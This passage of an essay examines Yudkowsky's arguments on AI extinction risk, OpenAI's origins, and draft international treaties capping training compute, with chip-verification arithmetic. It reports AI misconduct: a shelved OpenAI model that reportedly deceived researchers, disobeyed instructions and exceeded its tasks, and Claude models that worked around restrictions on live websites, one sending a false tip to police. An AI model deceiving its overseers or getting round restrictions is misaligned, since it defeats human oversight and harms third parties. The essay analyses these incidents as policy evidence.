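In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky predicted that the heads of major AI groups would still be writing articles about the folly of worrying even when someone was about to build AGI. But according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined other industry leaders in September 2026 in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. Either AGI is still some way off or Yudkowsky was wrong about what respectable people would say. He was more accurate about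 what they would do, since OpenAI launched three new models that same month.

He also doubts that a real disaster would help. By his "law of continued failure", a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit password will not become careful after thieves steal a hundred million passwords. He similarly told the Bankless hosts that COVID killed a million Americans and that, as far as he could tell, health agencies learned little from it. His view is too sweeping, because governments did learn from thalidomide, though they needed a disaster that people could see and whose cause they could agree on. In its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), MIRI quoted his advice that people can either act despite their uncertainty or wait until it is too late to help much.

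### Puerto Rico and the founding of OpenAI

Yudkowsky once thought powerful people were acting in time. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico to discuss the risks, and Elon Musk attended. Yudkowsky was evidently describing this conference when he told the Bankless hosts he had hoped that humanity would now start "acting like it cares". He said the result was OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything".

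The connection was probably looser than that. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalls many dinners about AI in 2015, particularly that summer, and says Musk was at many of them. Yudkowsky also left out that the conference led Musk, within days, to give the institute $10 million for AI safety research.

OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Its founders said they wanted AI to benefit humanity, without pressure to make money, and to spread as widely and evenly as possible. They also thought a leading laboratory should put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs in many hands could restrain the occasional bad actor.

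Yudkowsky thinks open-sourcing AI solves the wrong problem, since who has the technology matters only if somebody can control it. Musk had compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky borrowed the image: "Open sourcing all the demon summoning circles is not the correct solution." Even if someone found a way to run a powerful AI within safe limits, anyone with a copy could remove them. He also said that Musk chose openness so that his friends would stop calling him a Luddite, but he gave no evidence.

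OpenAI later became much more secretive and commercial. Yudkowsky called that an improvement, though not a big enough one, and said he would rename the company "ClosedAI" if he ran it. He also blamed OpenAI for spurring Google to move faster.

OpenAI very likely sped up AI development, but it is harder to show that the world would be safer without OpenAI. Google already owned DeepMind, and another company might have built large language models a little later and with less interest in safety. OpenAI also contributed to the visible progress in AI that, Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts, finally let him say what he thought without people dismissing him.

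### The record in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI found a serious problem before release. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

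To Altman's side, this is how the process should work. The tests caught the deception before the public could use the model, and the company cancelled a launch because of it. Yudkowsky can point out that a leading company trained a model that tried to deceive its makers, much as he had predicted, and that the tests may have missed other deception. The successor presumably did better on the tests, but its release alone does not show whether it was more honest or more skilled at deceiving people.

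Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude models already in use had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported the same month that one model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

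People survived this failure too, and changed something afterwards. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip. That delay is tolerable when the failure is a spam message, but a much more capable AI could do a great deal in two months.

The closest thing to a test of Yudkowsky's second step is the evaluation group METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Supporters of building first can fairly say there is still time to learn from mistakes. But if the models are safe mainly because they are weak, their safety so far is little evidence that the alignment methods would work on stronger ones, and that protection shrinks as models become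 more capable. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

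## Whether AI development can be stopped by international agreement

People who say that "the trajectory of AI is inevitable", the objection in one of Bartlett's chapter titles, may mean that rivals will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, that there is too much money in AI for anyone to stop, or that nobody could enforce a ban.

### Rivals, money and enforcement

The point about rivals is correct for any country that stops alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. It also notes that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying it would happen without him.

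Whether countries would race even if they could agree to stop depends on what they expect to win. If leaders believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If they believe it would kill everyone, including its builders, racing makes sense only if the other side is going to build it anyway. Both would then prefer to stop together, but each needs to be confident that the other has stopped. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes to provide that confidence without requiring the two governments to trust each other.

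The money at stake is a good reason to doubt that AI companies will stop voluntarily. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said on Clearer Thinking in May 2026 that AI companies sometimes seem to ask for regulation while their lobbyists appear to work hard to avoid it. Yet *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours, even if it reduced their growth. They have not endorsed a halt so far.

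Governments can also ban profitable things. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they phased out profitable chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was easier than stopping AI development would be, because industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals. Still, AI's profitability is mainly a reason to expect that a ban would be expensive and that companies would lobby against it.

Enforcement is the hardest of the three problems, and the answer depends on what exactly a ban would forbid.

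### What Yudkowsky proposed in TIME

Yudkowsky wrote his TIME article in March 2023 in response to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He wanted a moratorium, an internationally agreed and enforced ban on training AI systems above a set size. It had these parts:

- The ban on new large training runs would be indefinite and worldwide, with no exception for governments or militaries.
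- Countries would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips on which companies train their most capable models.
- Nobody could use more than a set amount of compute to train an AI, and this ceiling would fall over the years as algorithms became more efficient.
- Governments would track every GPU sold.
- Countries would immediately make agreements to stop the forbidden work from moving abroad.
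- As a last resort, they would use force against violators and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky would have liked one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but would have dropped it if it complicated matters. He also wanted governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of such an exchange. This meant risking a war in which others might use nuclear weapons. He was not calling for their use, though some readers thought he was.

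Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

Patel asked him why people should stop in 2023, when the models were not yet dangerous, instead of waiting for something like GPT-6. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could predict what the next models would do, and that stopping would become harder once businesses had built AI into everything. Algorithms would also keep improving during a halt, so starting one with weaker models would leave more time. This is a strong argument for preparing early but a weaker one for stopping early, because public support for a halt may depend on people seeing a danger for themselves.

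### Why chips are the point of control

A treaty would ideally forbid dangerous AI directly, but nobody can yet say which systems are dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore uses large training runs as a substitute. Inspectors would first rule out computers that could not support such a run, such as personal laptops, and then check that the rest are not doing one.

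Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs thousands of chips, which are much easier to find than software. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A few governments could therefore control nearly the whole supply.

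The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and training above 10^24 would be illegal, though people could keep using existing models. The 10^24 limit is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, and by 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25, beginning with GPT-4.

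Countries would also have to move any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. If each chip manages 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them need about four years to reach the limit:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 5 × 10^14) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

The rule doesn't cover home computers and many small laboratories, but it still makes illegal training very slow for anyone who stays below the size inspectors look for.

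### Secret data centres and better algorithms

Someone who hides more chips can break the limit much sooner. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million, which a government could easily afford. They would break the limit in just over three weeks and reach 10^25 FLOP in about eight months.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to find such a site, including satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious buildings. It says these methods would have difficulty detecting a data centre that was underwater or otherwise well hidden, or training spread over many small clusters. Scher and colleagues also suggest using whistleblowers, monitoring of electricity use and the two countries' own intelligence agencies. They think large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but might be built if governments came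 to see superintelligence as strategically valuable.

Under a treaty, governments could probably detect the huge projects that now produce frontier models, but not every cluster of 1,000 chips. Whether that is enough depends on how much compute superintelligence needs, which nobody knows.

Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. To hold ability steady, the ceiling C would have to fall at the same rate:

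C(t) = 10^24 ÷ 3^t

where t is the number of years since the treaty began. In just over four years the ceiling would reach 10^22, the level below which the draft requires no monitoring at all. Eventually ordinary computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and the authors think monitoring those would be wrong even if it worked. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

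For this reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which it describes as undesirable but necessary. It argues that the restrictions could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. But a good idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, and once AI can do much of the research, the small number of experts will no longer help. The draft acknowledges that its plan would suit 2025 better than a later year.

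### War, state power and lost benefits

An airstrike on another country's data centre could start a war. Under the draft treaty, countries would first use trade restrictions, visa bans and the UN Security Council. They could use targeted cyber or military attacks only in an emergency or after other methods had failed. They would have to limit the damage and end the attacks once the forbidden work stopped. MIRI argues that frightened governments might attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty, and that inspections would give them another option.

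The strength of that reply depends on the data centre. Suppose it has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and bombing it adds five percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. Bombing it then makes sense only if extinction is more than five times as bad as the war. Yudkowsky can easily accept such risks because he thinks extinction is close to certain if the work goes on. A less certain government has good reason to hesitate, and violators would know that.

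Another worry is that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers. They could decide who may train a capable AI, monitor researchers and restrict what they study. The United States and China would each have a veto. Scher and colleagues admit that this could help authoritarians, but they think the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument works only if somebody can control a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky denies. It is more persuasive to readers who worry about tyranny than to those who worry about extinction.

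A long halt would also delay whatever good advanced AI might do. Bourgon himself thinks a superintelligence that people could steer would be enormously useful. About 60 million people die each year, or 1.8 billion over thirty years. If superintelligence would prevent a share s of those deaths, then a thirty-year halt saves lives on balance, among roughly eight billion people now living, only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than

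1.8 × s ÷ 8 ≈ 0.23 × s

To be worth it, the halt has to cut the risk by about 23 percentage points if AI would prevent every death, or by about two points if AI would prevent a tenth of them. The halt is clearly worth it at Yudkowsky's level of pessimism. If the risk is 2.6%, as the blogger estimated, a halt that removed all of it would be worth it only if AI would prevent less than about 12% of deaths. Counting future generations makes the case for a halt much stronger.

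The draft treaty would keep some of these benefits, since it allows medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised systems. In this respect it is milder than the TIME article, which proposed shutting down the large clusters altogether.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

MIRI modelled much of its draft on nuclear treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, yet under START I, signed in 1991, they exchanged data from missile tests and let inspectors in. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors watch nuclear plants with cameras and sensors, much as they might watch data centres. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, also compares the plan to a military alliance in which former enemies join forces against an urgent common threat.

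AI chips are a bottleneck for companies building frontier models, much as enriched uranium and plutonium are for countries building nuclear bombs. These nuclear materials are hard to make and fairly easy to monitor.

But physics sets how much uranium a bomb needs, while the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. A thief can also copy a trained model in full and send it over the internet, which is impossible with a warhead. Chips have many more harmless and profitable uses than weapons-grade uranium, so a government has to check what people are doing with them as well as who owns them.

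The Non-Proliferation Treaty also demanded less of the leading powers. It let five countries keep their bombs while others promised not to build any, but an AI treaty would have to stop the leaders first, and it would have to work better. The world has survived four more countries building nuclear weapons outside the treaty. If Yudkowsky is right, it would not survive even one country building superintelligence. Arms control shows that bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but it has been far less reliable than a ban on superintelligence would need to be.

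### The most optimistic path

Bartlett also asked about "the most optimistic path to us surviving". A month earlier, Yudkowsky had told Patel that a sane world would shut AI development down and work on making people smarter. He did not expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, but he hoped that more intelligent humans might eventually solve it. He thought that enhancing people, unlike building an extremely smart AI, had a chance of going well.

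He called this a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. His other long shots included brain training to make people rationalise less, computer copies of human brains, and a billion polite chatbots spreading good sense on Twitter. He doubted there would be time for genetic engineering.

Bartlett's show notes link to Yudkowsky's 2022 essay on "death with dignity", where he suggested that people who expect to lose should still work to raise humanity's log odds of survival, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). By that measure, moving the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about as much as moving it from 50% to 67%, since both double the odds. This helps explain why he campaigned for a treaty that he thought governments were very unlikely to adopt. He told Patel that friends had assured him people outside the technology industry were open to stopping, and that not trying seemed foolish.

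### The role of investors

Bartlett ended by asking what role venture capitalists play. As a venture capitalist at Redpoint, he had an interest in the answer. Three episodes earlier, two of his colleagues there had appeared on The Logan Bartlett Show in an episode billed as explaining why AI "Will Be Bigger Than Mobile".

An investor can lose only the money invested but may make many times that if the company succeeds. If the company's AI kills everyone, the investor dies too, but so do billions of people who had no share in the profits. Even a careful investor therefore has too little reason to avoid a small risk of catastrophe. One firm's refusal to invest would change little, because another would probably take its place, and the largest training runs now depend more on big technology companies than on venture funds. Investors probably have more influence through the start-ups they choose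 and the laws they support or oppose.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued the opposite of Yudkowsky's position in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published a month after Bartlett's episode. He argued that human intelligence has produced almost everything good in the modern world, and that AI will give everyone more intelligence to draw on, for example by tutoring children and assisting scientists. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI, so American companies should build it as fast as they can. Yudkowsky had written in TIME that anyone who talks of an arms race is a fool.

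Andreessen dismissed extinction by AI as a category error, because a machine will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". This misses Yudkowsky's argument, which is about systems that pursue goals competently, whether or not they are alive. OpenAI's shelved model reportedly tried to deceive researchers, and it did not have to be alive to do so. Andreessen was fairer when he warned that some people who call for AI regulation stand to profit from it, though venture capitalists also stand to gain if AI is left unregulated. Ben Thompson, who questioned him for Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, largely agreed with him but pressed him to expand on some of his arguments.

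### From an article to draft treaties

Yudkowsky's proposal came up at a White House press briefing within days, but no government took it up. Supporters then began writing it into legal form. An early draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would postpone human-level AI until the international community was confident of controlling it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Such different people could all sign the short statement because it did not specify who would inspect whom. MIRI's draft agreement, which followed in November,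 specifies this in fifteen articles, but MIRI admits that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

They think a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to change that, and many experts put the risk at around that level. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading laboratory, told Bartlett's show later in 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation might be 10–25%. In September 2026 he warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). If he is even roughly right, a treaty that takes years to negotiate will come too late.

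Bourgon argued for a treaty in a May 2026 episode of Clearer Thinking, which covered chip tracking, inspections and whether resignation is part of the danger. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who questioned Nate Soares about a binding freeze, called the idea controversial "to say the least", but noted that a surprising range of prominent people thought Soares worth hearing.

In a poll from around the time the TIME article appeared, 46% of Americans, and 60% of adults under 30, were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end human life on Earth. But people who worry about extinction may not want a worldwide ban, let alone airstrikes to enforce one.

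On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The US government chose voluntary commitments, so a company could later drop them.

Days before the accord, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November, and to open a channel for serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name "super intelligence" is misleading because the White House prefers that term for AI of every kind. Analysts told ABC News that the two countries share the risk but that competition between them remains a concern (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

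MIRI had suggested something similar as an early step. In its plan, the two governments would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and start tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels and warn each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The summit produced the channel, but it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.
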